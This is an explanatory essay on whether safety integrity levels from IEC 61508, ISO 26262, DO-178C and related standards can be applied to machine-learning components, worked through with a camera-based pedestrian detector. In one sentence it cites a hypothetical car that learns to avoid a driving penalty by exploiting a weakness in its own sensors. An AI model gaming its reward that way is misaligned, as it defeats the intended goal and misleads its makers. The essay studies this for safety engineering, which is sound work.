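# Do software integrity levels fit machine-learning software?

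## What a software integrity level is

A software integrity level is a grade that engineers give to software, or to the safety function it helps perform, according to how much risk depends on it. Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. Cars use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the highest. Aircraft use design assurance levels (DAL) A to E, with A the highest. In each scheme, developers must do more work and provide more evidence for a higher grade before anyone relies on the software.

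The idea of a software integrity level dates from the years when software began to replace relays. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, writes that electromechanical relays handled the logic in industrial protection systems before the 1980s, and that many engineers were reluctant to adopt programmable controllers when they arrived. They found relays easier to understand and verify. Software faults could stay hidden for long periods until a particular operating condition triggered them, and because programs were easy to change, it was also easy to break them.

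Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, traces the idea of a level to guidelines that the British Health and Safety Executive wrote for programmable systems. The idea was then used in IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. The 2010 edition is still current, and IEC (2025) is a draft of the definitions for a third edition. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, describes ISO 26262 as an adaptation of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, was developed separately.

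### From a hazard to a line of code

A safety function is an action that keeps a risk at an accepted level, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. The *IEC61508 Guide* distinguishes two kinds of requirement for a safety function. Hazard analysis determines what the function must do, and risk assessment determines the required likelihood that it will do it. The integrity level belongs to the second kind.

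The work starts with the equipment rather than the software. A team of people who design, operate and maintain the plant ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum and the water are hazards, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the machine runs. The team then compares the risk with the risk that the owner, the regulator or society accepts. They close some of the gap by other means, such as a relief valve or a dike. The safety function must provide the remaining risk reduction, and the amount determines its SIL. If a function is needed once a year and fails one time in 200, a hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. That much risk reduction requires SIL 2.

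Next the engineers write the function down in a software requirements specification. Lundteigen gives sample entries: the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure, do so within 500 milliseconds, vote two-out-of-three across redundant pressure transmitters, go to a predefined safe state on an invalid signal, and satisfy the requirements for SIL 2. Programmers refine these entries into an architecture, then modules, then code, and someone checks the result of each step against the previous one. A reviewer can then trace a line of code back to a sentence in the specification, and from there to a hazard.

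Aircraft developers follow much the same sequence under ARP4754B, a companion standard to DO-178C. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, they analyse the hazards of the aircraft's functions, set the design assurance level by the severity of each failure condition, and pass that level down to the subsystems, then to their electronics and software. They apply DO-178C only once the software has its level.

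A level therefore depends on more than the software. The same filtering routine could be used in both a SIL 3 shutdown system and a coffee machine. According to a 2005 IEC text, now on the automation company Omron's help page *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, a SIL applies to the function from end to end, and software in isolation has none. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software whose developers used techniques good enough for a particular function at SIL 3.

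### Three meanings of a level

Used as shorthand, "SIL 3" can mean three different things. It can mean a target, where so much risk depends on a function that it needs the third of four grades of trust. It can mean a range of failure rates, which for a function in continuous use is between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 100 million. Or it can mean the development methods that the standard's tables list for that level.

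Bishop shows how integrity levels acquired several meanings. The British regulator introduced them as an alternative to probabilities, because engineers thought they could not treat design faults, especially software faults, probabilistically. At that stage, a level already denoted both the required behaviour of the whole function and a suitable set of software development methods. IEC 61508 later added failure-rate bands, which implied that the software's own failure rate should stay within the band.

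This last step causes trouble because of the difference between two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time through physical degradation, such as when a contact welds shut or a capacitor dries out. Observing enough capacitors for long enough makes it possible to estimate their failure rate. A systematic failure follows from a fault in specification, design or production, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer confuses bar with kilopascals, every copy of the program misreads the pressure every time. Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic.

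The IEC concludes, in the text that Omron reproduces, that only for random hardware failures can engineers generally show with numbers that they have met the target, and that they have to judge measures against systematic failure qualitatively. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, likewise present the rate table as a relation between SIL and random hardware failures. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, adds that IEC 61508 deliberately omits probabilities for systematic failure, and that the subject remains controversial among specialists.

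IEC 61508 uses systematic capability in place of a failure rate. Silmetric (2014), a training and assessment firm, quotes the definition of systematic capability as a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of the confidence that an element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of a given SIL. An element is a component such as a controller or a software library. Ladkin describes systematic capability as a non-numerical quality that indicates how appropriate it is to use the element in a function of a given SIL. The software part of the standard, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), grades its techniques according to the systematic capability that developers need.

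IEC 61508 applies its failure-rate bands to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and grades the software inside it by systematic capability. ISO 26262 similarly sets hourly failure-rate targets for random hardware failures but none for software.

A case from Bishop shows how far the three meanings can differ. A team had built a safety-related program of 200,000 lines using a process that complied with SIL 1. They had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and from the trend Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. A worst-case formula then gave a mean time to dangerous failure of 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The program later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the prediction was probably pessimistic, but even an assumption that Bishop called unjustified raised the estimate only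 to 14,000 hours. The process therefore complied with SIL 1, although the estimated failure rate was well above the SIL 1 limit. The system was still acceptable because other protection outside the software guarded against most of the danger.

Bishop concluded that there is no technical basis for linking the listed techniques to the rates, and he proposed a separate name for the software grade. Despite his proposal, some publications still link software grades to failure rates. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, matches SIL, ASIL and DAL to hourly failure rates to give AI designers a rough guide, and concedes that this does the standards a disservice. He quotes both DO-178C and the American military standard MIL-STD-882E to the effect that nobody can put a probability on software failure as one does for hardware. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025),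 a report by an expert committee of the American National Academies, compares the 5 per cent error of a good image classifier with software requirements that "enable critical subsystems to have failure rates below" one in a billion, citing the software part of IEC 61508. That part contains methods, and the standard sets no such failure rate for software, though the comparison may still be a useful warning about image classifiers.

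### Five schemes side by side

IEC 62304 defines classes for medical software, and IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, defines integrity levels. The table lists both with the three schemes already described. QM, at the bottom of the ASIL scale, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

| Scheme | Grades, lowest to highest | What assigns the grade | What the grade demands of software |
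|---|---|---|---|
| SIL (IEC 61508, general industry) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The risk reduction that the safety function has to supply | A matching systematic capability, by way of graded tables of techniques |
| ASIL (ISO 26262, road vehicles) | QM, A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability of the hazardous event | Graded tables of design, coding and test methods; no failure rate |
| DAL (DO-178C, aircraft) | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure condition for the aircraft and the people in it | 0, 26, 62, 69 and 71 objectives, of which 0, 5, 8, 21 and 33 need independent checks |
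| Software safety class (IEC 62304 with its 2015 amendment, medical devices) | A, B, C | The worst injury to which a software failure could contribute, after risk controls outside the software | More process steps per class: architecture and unit verification from B, full detailed design at C |
| Integrity level (IEEE 1012, general) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Consequence of an error, combined with its likelihood | A minimum set of verification and validation tasks, larger at each level |

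The letters can mislead people who move between industries, because A is the most demanding level for aircraft software and the least demanding class for medical device software. The assignment column shows a more interesting difference. A function's SIL depends on both how often hazardous events occur and how severe they are, while the aircraft level depends on severity. Under IEC 62304, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, with probability 1, and then consider what injury could follow.

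*Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky, 2019) reports two comparisons of integrity levels across cars, aviation, industrial automation, nuclear power, railways and space. Blanquart and colleagues found that the level schemes were not fundamentally different and could be treated as instances of a single scheme. Ledinot and colleagues compared what the levels require of software developers and found that some differences were of principle rather than degree. Together, these findings suggest that arguments about the target a level sets will usually carry over from one industry to another, but arguments about methods may not. Showing that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C is therefore only weak evidence that it cannot meet ISO 26262.

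DO-178C also shows most clearly how demands grow from one level to the next. Each of its objectives is something developers must achieve and document, such as ensuring that the high-level requirements satisfy the system's safety requirements. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, applicants should satisfy all the objectives for their software's level. Rapita Systems, a maker of test tools, counts no objectives at level E, 26 at D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A.

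The biggest step is from level D, which leaves most of the program's internals to the developer, to level C, which adds detailed requirements for the parts and reviews of the source code. From C upwards, the total number of objectives barely changes, and the extra burden comes largely from independence. Ansys' *What is DO-178C?* defines independence as verification of an item by someone other than its author. Rapita Systems counts 5 objectives with independence at level D, 8 at C, 21 at B and 33 at A; other published counts are slightly lower.

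IEC 61508 instead increases its requirements through tables that mark each technique as recommended, highly recommended and so on for each SIL. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain why. In one of Lundteigen's examples, computer-aided checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4.

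### A learned model and how it comes about

Every scheme in the table assumes that people decide what the software should do and then write it. A car's automatic emergency brake may rely on a forward-facing camera. Many times a second, software marks each pedestrian it finds in the camera image with a box and a score. Other, ordinary software tracks the boxes from image to image, estimates how soon the car would hit the person, and applies the brakes if the score is high and the time is short. The safety function is to brake for people in the car's path. At the level of the car, it can fail by not braking for someone who is there, or by braking hard when no one is there and another car is close behind.

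Lohn describes how engineers would write braking software by hand. The designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its radar and its speed, and writes those decisions into code. Colleagues review the code and test whether the responses match the decisions. Nobody has managed to write such rules well for detecting pedestrians in camera images. It is hard to list the conditions that identify a person in a few thousand pixels, at dusk, half behind a parked van. The box-drawing software in the example is therefore a neural network, a learned model whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data.

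Training it begins with labels. People go through a large collection of road images and draw a box around every pedestrian. The network itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out more or less at random. The training program feeds an image through the chain and compares the boxes that come out with the boxes that people drew. A formula called the loss function turns the discrepancy into a single number, which grows with missed pedestrians, with wrong object types and with boxes in the wrong place. The program then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that make the average

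L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as it can, where x_i is one of the n training images, y_i the boxes that people drew on it, f_θ(x_i) the boxes that the network produces, and ℓ the loss for that image.

When the loss stops falling, the engineers freeze the network, store its parameters, and install the same copy in every car. The network doesn't learn further on the road, so any later improvement requires a new version with new parameters.

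Before release, engineers test the network on images that they held back from training. This hold-out test detects a network that has merely memorised its training images. But as Lohn points out, engineers almost always draw the hold-out images at random from the same collection as the training images. If the collection contains few wheelchair users at night in the rain, so does the test, and a good score is almost no evidence of how the network performs on them.

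No one expects the score to be perfect. The National Academies committee notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that a network with zero loss on its training images may still make mistakes on new ones. Statistical theory offers bounds on the error, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

The frozen network repeats its mistakes. If it misses a person in an image, then, barring a hardware fault, it will miss that person whenever it is given exactly the same image, in every car that runs that version. Wear doesn't cause these misses, so if they count as failures at all, they are systematic failures under the definitions above.

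The other feature concerns the chain from hazard to code. In a neural network, this chain stops at the requirement "detect pedestrians in the car's path", because no reviewer can trace an individual parameter back to a requirement. According to Lundteigen, the training data supply the specification implicitly. Developers can use traditional methods to specify, write and check the program that carries out the network's arithmetic, but that program can be free of faults and still output an image with no box around the pedestrian.

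Because the network does part of a driver's job, it might be better to certify it as society certifies drivers and pilots, by examination and hours of experience, than to give it a software grade. Lohn considered this route for AI and thought it promising but did not expect it soon. Human operators differ, which gives some protection against everybody making the same mistake at once. A fleet of identical networks lacks that protection, but engineers can test the one network in far more depth than they could test each driver. For both reasons, he judged the software standards more applicable for now.

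### Levels of automation and capability thresholds

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation are easy to confuse with integrity levels. They run from level 0, where the human driver does everything, to level 5, where the vehicle drives itself under all conditions. They describe who drives, not how trustworthy any component must be, and a higher level doesn't mean safer engineering. An automatic emergency brake intervenes only for a moment, so a car with no other assistance is at SAE level 0. Yet Lohn lists some kinds of unwanted braking among the typical hazards at ASIL D, the highest automotive integrity level. Automation can still raise a function's ASIL, because a driver who no longer watches the road cannot step in when the function fails.

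Software integrity levels differ from the capability thresholds published by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build general-purpose AI models. These companies test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they tighten their safeguards once it can. A function's integrity level depends instead on how much harm would follow if it failed at its task. The pedestrian detector has no significant dangerous abilities, so it would fall below every capability threshold, whatever ASIL the emergency brake requires.

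## Assigning a level to a function that uses a learned model

Before a team can put a learned model into a safety function, it has to decide which level the function needs. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that, for SILs, this step needs no change. Braband works for the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland.

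### The black-box argument

In an ordinary control system, sensors report the state of some equipment, a controller processes the readings, and actuators act on the equipment. The SIL depends on what happens if the controller behaves wrongly, and on whether anything else would limit the damage. An analyst can work this out without knowing what is inside the controller. If a valve stays open when it should close, the tank overflows whether the command came from relays, a program or a neural network.

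Hazard analysis therefore treats the controller as a black box. The controller can be a learned model, so the same methods give its function a SIL. Braband and Schäbe accept that the rules for assessing whether the system meets the SIL may differ. They treat the model's errors statistically, but only after the SIL is known.

They apply the argument to several uses of AI. A nursing robot that gives medicine or carries patients would surely need a SIL. So would an autonomous driving system, because it can cause accidents. For speech recognition, face recognition and data processing, the need for a SIL depends on how the output is used. Software that sorts holiday photographs by face needs none, but the same software might need one if it unlocked the door to a high-voltage room. In their view, an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. Every system needs a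 hazard and risk analysis, even if only to show that it needs no SIL.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to both DAL and SIL. The white paper comes from DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors include engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. It describes ten steps for developing a system with a learned component. Engineers assess the hazards, choose an architecture, and then assign the component a DAL or SIL according to how severely its failures would affect the system. They specify the component, select data and train the model only after assigning the level. Most of the white paper concerns seven challenges that machine learning raises for certification, such as data quality and explainability. It places each challenge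 at a particular step, but none at the step where engineers assign the level.

Analysts might overlook some hazards if learned models fail in ways that hand-written code does not. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) considered this possibility for cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They agree that some faults are peculiar to machine learning, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network structure, but argue that these faults can only make the component give a wrong output for some input, which is the form most software failures take. They reach a similar conclusion about models that learn by pursuing a reward. A car might learn to avoid a penalty for driving too close by exploiting a weakness in its own sensors. This would surprise its makers, but they could still trace it to a fault in the reward.

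The usual methods for finding hazards also work without examining a function's internals. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the American road safety agency NHTSA, lists each system's functions and applies seven phrases to each, including "loss of function", "less than intended", "intermittent" and "not requested". For the pedestrian detector, these four phrases suggest no boxes at all, some people without a box, boxes that flicker from one image to the next, and boxes around nobody. An analyst can ask what the car would do in each case without looking at the model's parameters.

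### Severity, exposure and controllability

In cars, engineers derive the level from three ratings of each hazardous event. Severity is how badly the event could injure people. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm. Brewer and colleagues reproduce the classes from ISO 26262:

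| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
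| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

The standard then gives an ASIL for each combination. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes a shortcut of adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero in any of the three ratings, gives no ASIL. Engineers repeat this for every driving situation they can identify and assign the hazard the highest ASIL they find. Brewer and colleagues used 48 situations for lane centering and 201 for ordinary hydraulic brakes.

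Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in town, the camera network fails to detect them, and the emergency brake does not engage. Illustrative ratings would be S3 for severity because the pedestrian may die, E4 for exposure because cars meet pedestrians on most trips, and C1 for controllability because an attentive driver would see the pedestrian and brake. The sum is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives ASIL B. Now suppose a manufacturer installs the same network, with the same parameters, in a driverless shuttle. Severity and exposure stay the same, but controllability becomes C3 because nobody can brake. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the function needs ASIL D.

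This calculation does not include the network's error rate. Exposure counts dangerous situations, not failures, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred gets the same ASIL as one that misses one in a million. We would expect this from the black-box argument, because whether the network is good enough is a separate question.

Unnecessary braking needs its own rating, which can be ASIL D even with an engaged driver, as Brewer and colleagues found for brake faults. Salay and colleagues explain that a hazard's ASIL passes to the safety goal that addresses it and then to the requirements derived from that goal. In the car with a driver, "find every pedestrian" could therefore carry ASIL B while "never report a pedestrian who isn't there" carries ASIL D. Programmers might put two such requirements into separate modules, but a network uses the same parameters for both. Its developers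 would probably have to treat the whole network as ASIL D, or find another way to stop a false detection from causing hard braking.

The driver's part in the rating also explains why the ASIL can rise when the network stays the same. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposal for representing risk in automated driving, notes that ISO 26262 combines risk reduction and integrity in the ASIL. A function's SIL covers only the risk that other protection, such as a relief valve, has not removed. The driver's ability to brake is also protection, but engineers count it when they determine the ASIL. *Risk Management Core* says that combining risk reduction and integrity worked for driver assistance, but it separates them for automated driving.

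### Drivers who stop watching, and cars without drivers

Controllability assumes an average driver with normal training and in a suitable condition to drive. Automation can undermine that assumption. Brewer and colleagues studied lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in its lane. At SAE level 2, where the car controls both steering and speed but the driver must keep watching the road, they rated five hazards, first for an attentive driver and then for an inattentive one. Four of the hazards were ASIL B with the attentive driver but rose to ASIL D with the inattentive one, which was also their rating at SAE levels 3 to 5. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was ASIL D throughout.

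These ratings cast doubt on Braband and Schäbe's remark that assistance systems normally need no SIL. The remark applies only if a human can always override the system, and a driver who has looked away can't be relied on to do so. In simulator experiments that Brewer and colleagues cite, drivers who had spent less than an hour in automated driving took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 11 to 21 metres in that time. Other studies suggest that drivers need around ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

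The black-box argument has a deeper difficulty, because controllability can depend on how well the model usually performs. A driver would stay alert if the system made a mistake every day, but probably not if it made one once a year. The analyst therefore has to know something about the model. Brewer and colleagues treat the inattentive driver as foreseeable misuse. Salay and colleagues think this may be too simple, because automation can erode a driver's skills and cause harm without any malfunction or misuse. They recommend broadening the definition of hazard in ISO 26262.

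Inattentive drivers make the analysis harder, but an analyst who is unsure how drivers will behave can assume the worst, C3, and still assign an ASIL. Some functions will then get a higher level than they would need with an attentive driver. C1 remains plausible for a car whose only assistance is the emergency brake, because the driver is still doing the driving. If the manufacturer adds lane centering and automatic speed control, it should reconsider the C1 rating, even if the brake itself doesn't change.

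When the car has no driver at all, Brewer and colleagues find no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability, and they choose C3. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the driver-based classes cannot apply directly at SAE levels 4 and 5, and propose two supplementary measures. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit themselves. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state in time. It has four classes, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no usable fallback. Shinde and colleagues compare what the designers claim with what tests support in a given situation:

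ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed

Suppose that designers claim T0 for a truck because it has duplicate steering, brakes and computers. On a road with blocked shoulders, tests show that the truck can only stop in its lane, so they support a level no better than T2. Under the rules that Shinde and colleagues propose, this gap of 2 makes the claim invalid for that road. The company must change the design or exclude the road from the truck's operating conditions.

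This is a useful check on a fallback system, but it would be a mistake to use it to lower the ASIL. Engineers assign the ASIL at the concept stage, before they know the details of the design, and a fallback system is part of the design. It would be safer to rate the hazard C3 and treat the fallback as separate protection with its own requirements. There is a stronger case for including predictability in the rating. Shinde and colleagues quote a definition of controllability that mentions only the driver's reactions, but the definition that Brewer and colleagues quote covers "the persons involved", who may include people near the vehicle. Under that definition, a pedestrian who sees the shuttle coming and steps back already contributes to controllability.

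### Reuse and retraining

A team may want to reuse a model that already has evidence for one level. Brewer and colleagues describe a problem with such reuse, using electric power steering as an example. If the steering motor fails in an ordinary car, the system can gradually switch off its assistance and warn the driver, who can still turn the wheel by hand. If lane centering uses the same motor and nobody is ready to steer, switching off is no longer safe unless another system, such as the brakes, can steer the car until the driver takes over.

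The same thing happened to the pedestrian detector when it moved from the car to the shuttle. Reuse is consistent with the black-box argument, because a new function needs a new analysis. The danger is that a busy team will copy the old level and evidence into the new project.

Suppose that the manufacturer retrains the network with additional images and sends the update to every car. If the brake still does the same job in the same conditions, a missed pedestrian has the same consequences as before, so the ASIL stays the same. But the manufacturer loses much of its safety evidence. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that two networks may differ greatly inside while behaving similarly. This makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

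Delseny and colleagues leave updates out of their analysis, but their account of railway rules shows how regulators could handle them. European law requires railway operators to assess the risk of every technical, organisational or operational modification. They can do this by comparing the new system with a similar existing one. In France, the operator must show that the differences neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones. For a retrained network, a better average score would not be enough to show this, because the new version might find more pedestrians overall but miss some wheelchair users whom the old one found. An update therefore makes it harder to show that the function still meets its level, but gives no reason to change how engineers assign the level. If the update also extends the function, for example to higher speeds, they need to repeat the hazard analysis.

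### Models without a fixed function

Unlike the learned models discussed so far, a general-purpose model has no single function. A large language model, for example, can answer questions, draft letters and write programs. Engineers therefore cannot begin to assign it a level. As Delseny and colleagues point out, aircraft engineers have to define the functions before they can assess any hazards. Phrases such as "less than intended" also have no meaning until someone has said what is intended. Braband and Schäbe's black box sits between the sensors and actuators of a particular piece of equipment. A language model on its own is not connected to any equipment, so the black-box argument fails for the model as a product.

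Analysts can assign an integrity level to a function that uses a learned model once the model has a specific job. For example, a hospital might use a language model to turn doctors' dictated prescriptions into settings for an infusion pump. Analysts can then base the function's level on the likely injury from a dose ten times too high and the chance that a nurse would notice the error.

The developer might seek a general approval that the hospital could then rely on. Aircraft manufacturers already use general-purpose processors whose inner workings they cannot fully examine. Delseny and colleagues explain that confidence in such a processor comes partly from long and widespread use, and partly from testing it together with the software that runs on it. A processor also has an instruction set, which strictly specifies how software can interact with it. They conclude that this approach hardly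 carries over to machine learning, in part because a component built for one task won't be used as widely. That reason is weaker for a popular general-purpose model, which may have many users. But such a model has nothing like an instruction set, since people can type anything into it, and a good record in drafting letters is poor evidence that it will get doses right.

Giving every general-purpose model the highest level as a precaution would not help, because developers would still have no safety goal to work towards and testers could not say which outputs count as dangerous.

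Assigning a level is hardest when the deployment is open-ended, such as a model that helps plant operators with whatever comes up. Systems-theoretic process analysis, a second method that Brewer and colleagues used for lane centering, may partly solve this problem. Engineers using it examine the commands that a controller can issue and identify the circumstances in which giving or withholding each one would be hazardous. If the model can operate only three valves and a pump, they can work out the worst that each command could do without predicting what the operators will ask. They can then assign a level using the list of commands in place of the usual list of functions. They cannot do this if the model can write and run its own programs with wide access to the plant's computers, or if it gives advice that people may act on in any way they choose, because then nobody can complete the list.

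## What counts as a failure when the specification is incomplete

Once a function has an integrity level, its developers must show that it fails rarely enough. In IEC 61508, a unit fails when it stops providing a required function or operates in any way other than as required. Applying this definition takes a requirement to compare the unit's behavior with. If the specification requires the software to trip the reactor at 80 bar and the software does nothing at 85, it has failed, and engineers who disagree can settle the matter by reading the specification.

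### A requirement made of examples

The pedestrian detector's written requirement is one short phrase, "detect pedestrians in the car's path". In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) lists what a phrase like this leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person may be, and how many consecutive images the network may get wrong before the car does something unsafe. Engineers can settle some of this in writing. They could, for example, require the network to find anyone taller than 80 centimetres who is within 60 metres and at least half visible. They would still have to decide about a child in a pushchair, a man lying in the road and somebody in a carnival costume, and no list would cover every case.

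Labelled images take the place of the missing written specification. The National Academies committee points out that a specification made of data is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers have to assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that an image that falls between two training images should get an answer between their labels. The committee warns that this is difficult to achieve with some learning algorithms.

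Suppose the network draws no box around a person in three different images. The first is from the training collection, and an annotator had drawn a box around the person. The second is also from the collection, but the annotator overlooked the person, so the network's output matches the label and is still wrong. The third shows someone on an electric unicycle, and the collection contains nothing like it. All three misses are failures of the car, because it should brake for people and it didn't, but only the first clearly departs from what the network's developers required, because it contradicts a label.

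A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the same difference. An experimental Uber vehicle hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that the system sensed her and the bicycle as an obstacle, but that its classification kept changing and resetting in the five seconds before the collision. The collision was clearly a failure, even though people could disagree about the right label for a woman pushing a bicycle.

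Ladkin calls a domain precise if questions about it have determinate answers, as in arithmetic, and vague otherwise. Learned models usually deal with vague domains, but they can still be accurate, and experts can judge their accuracy by comparing the models' answers with real outcomes. So vagueness alone doesn't make it impossible to count failures. People agree about most street images, and developers can avoid some of the remaining disputes by changing the requirement. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) suggests requiring the network to detect all obstacles, human or not. Testers would no longer need to decide whether an obstacle is a pedestrian, though the car might brake for an empty cardboard box.

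### Five problems for verification

Verification means checking a product against its specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a guidance document usually cited as TR 5469, lists five problems with verifying AI systems, all of which apply to the pedestrian detector.

The most basic problem is that no specification exists beforehand. A tester can usually check the network's bounding boxes only against another set of human labels, which contain mistakes of their own.

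Testers also cannot separate one behaviour from the others. In a hand-written program, they might find the routine that handles night driving and test it by itself. The network has no such routine because it uses the same parameters for night and day, and for adults and children, so correcting one case can disturb the others.

Test coverage is limited because there are so many possible images, and it is hard even to define. The National Academies committee explains that each image has so many pixel values that every image is far from every other, so there is no obvious way to say whether a set of test images fills the space of possible images.

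The behaviour of the network is also hard to predict. The committee gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It correctly recognised a picture of a school bus, but classified the picture as an ostrich after researchers changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

The last problem is drift. Streets change after the car has left the factory, as they did when rental scooters appeared, so a frozen network's error rate can rise even though nothing inside the car has changed.

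### Harm without malfunction

Suppose a car fails to brake for a wheelchair user on a wet night. Investigators find no broken part and no bug, only that the network produced no bounding box around the person. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and it is hard to identify a malfunction here.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the title "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses risks from foreseeable misuse and from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance that can cause harm though nothing has malfunctioned. Burton and Herd explain that an insufficiency stays hidden until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. In the example, the triggering condition is the combination of a wheelchair, darkness and rain.

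The standard distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. The car has a specification insufficiency if nobody considered wheelchair users when writing the requirements, and a performance insufficiency if the requirements include them but the network still misses them. Engineers try to find as many triggering conditions as they can and make the car safe under each. They must also set an acceptance criterion for every safety goal, which may be a number such as a tolerable accident rate, and derive criteria for parts of the system such as perception.

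The boundary between an insufficiency and a systematic failure is not sharp. Under the IEC 61508 definition, which ISO/IEC repeat, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, documentation or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure. Failing to detect the wheelchair user fits this definition quite well, because the cause was a gap in the requirements or the training images and the remedy is to retrain the network.

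ISO 21448 therefore adds less to the theory than it may seem to, but in practice it means a manufacturer can't end the investigation by showing that every part did what its design required. The manufacturer has to ask whether the design was good enough for the street.

### Random or systematic?

Braband and Schäbe disagree with the systematic reading. They start from the premise that functional safety requires a predictable system. In an ordinary system, developers take so many measures against systematic failures that they can neglect what remains, and they keep random hardware failures below a set limit. A learned model is predictable only statistically. Its developers fit its parameters to a sample, so the parameters vary with the sample and some of the model's decisions will be wrong. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the software itself contributes random dangerous failures and must receive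 part of the budget the standard allows for them.

They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement X. Among left objects, X follows a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L. Among right objects, it follows another, with mean m_R and standard deviation σ_R. The classifier answers "left" if X is at most some threshold z, and "right" if X is greater. Because the two bell curves overlap, it can make two kinds of error:

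α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), the probability of calling a left object "right"

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R), the probability of calling a right object "left"

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Suppose left objects average 10, right objects average 14, both standard deviations are 1, and the threshold is 12. Then α and β are both 1 − Φ(2), or about 0.023.

In practice, developers have to estimate the means and standard deviations from examples. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with an unfavourable confidence bound, which the true value exceeds only with a small probability γ. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, the unfavourable values are a high m_L and a high σ_L. (They specify the high bound on m_L in the text, but their printed formula gives the low one, which would make the classifier look better than it is.) They then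 add γ once for the mean and once for the standard deviation, so the probability to put in the budget is α + 2γ.

For a SIL 1 function that acts on demand, the probability of failure must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI, and divide the AI's share into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The example classifier passes on the estimates alone, because its estimated α of 0.023 is below 0.025. But if those estimates come from 100 left objects, the bounds are about 10.23 for the mean and 1.19 for the standard deviation, and α rises to about 0.068, so the classifier fails. The developers could make it pass by moving the threshold from 12 to about 12.56, but the estimated β would then rise from 0.023 to about 0.075. Similarly, a threshold that makes the pedestrian detector miss fewer pedestrians causes more unnecessary braking.

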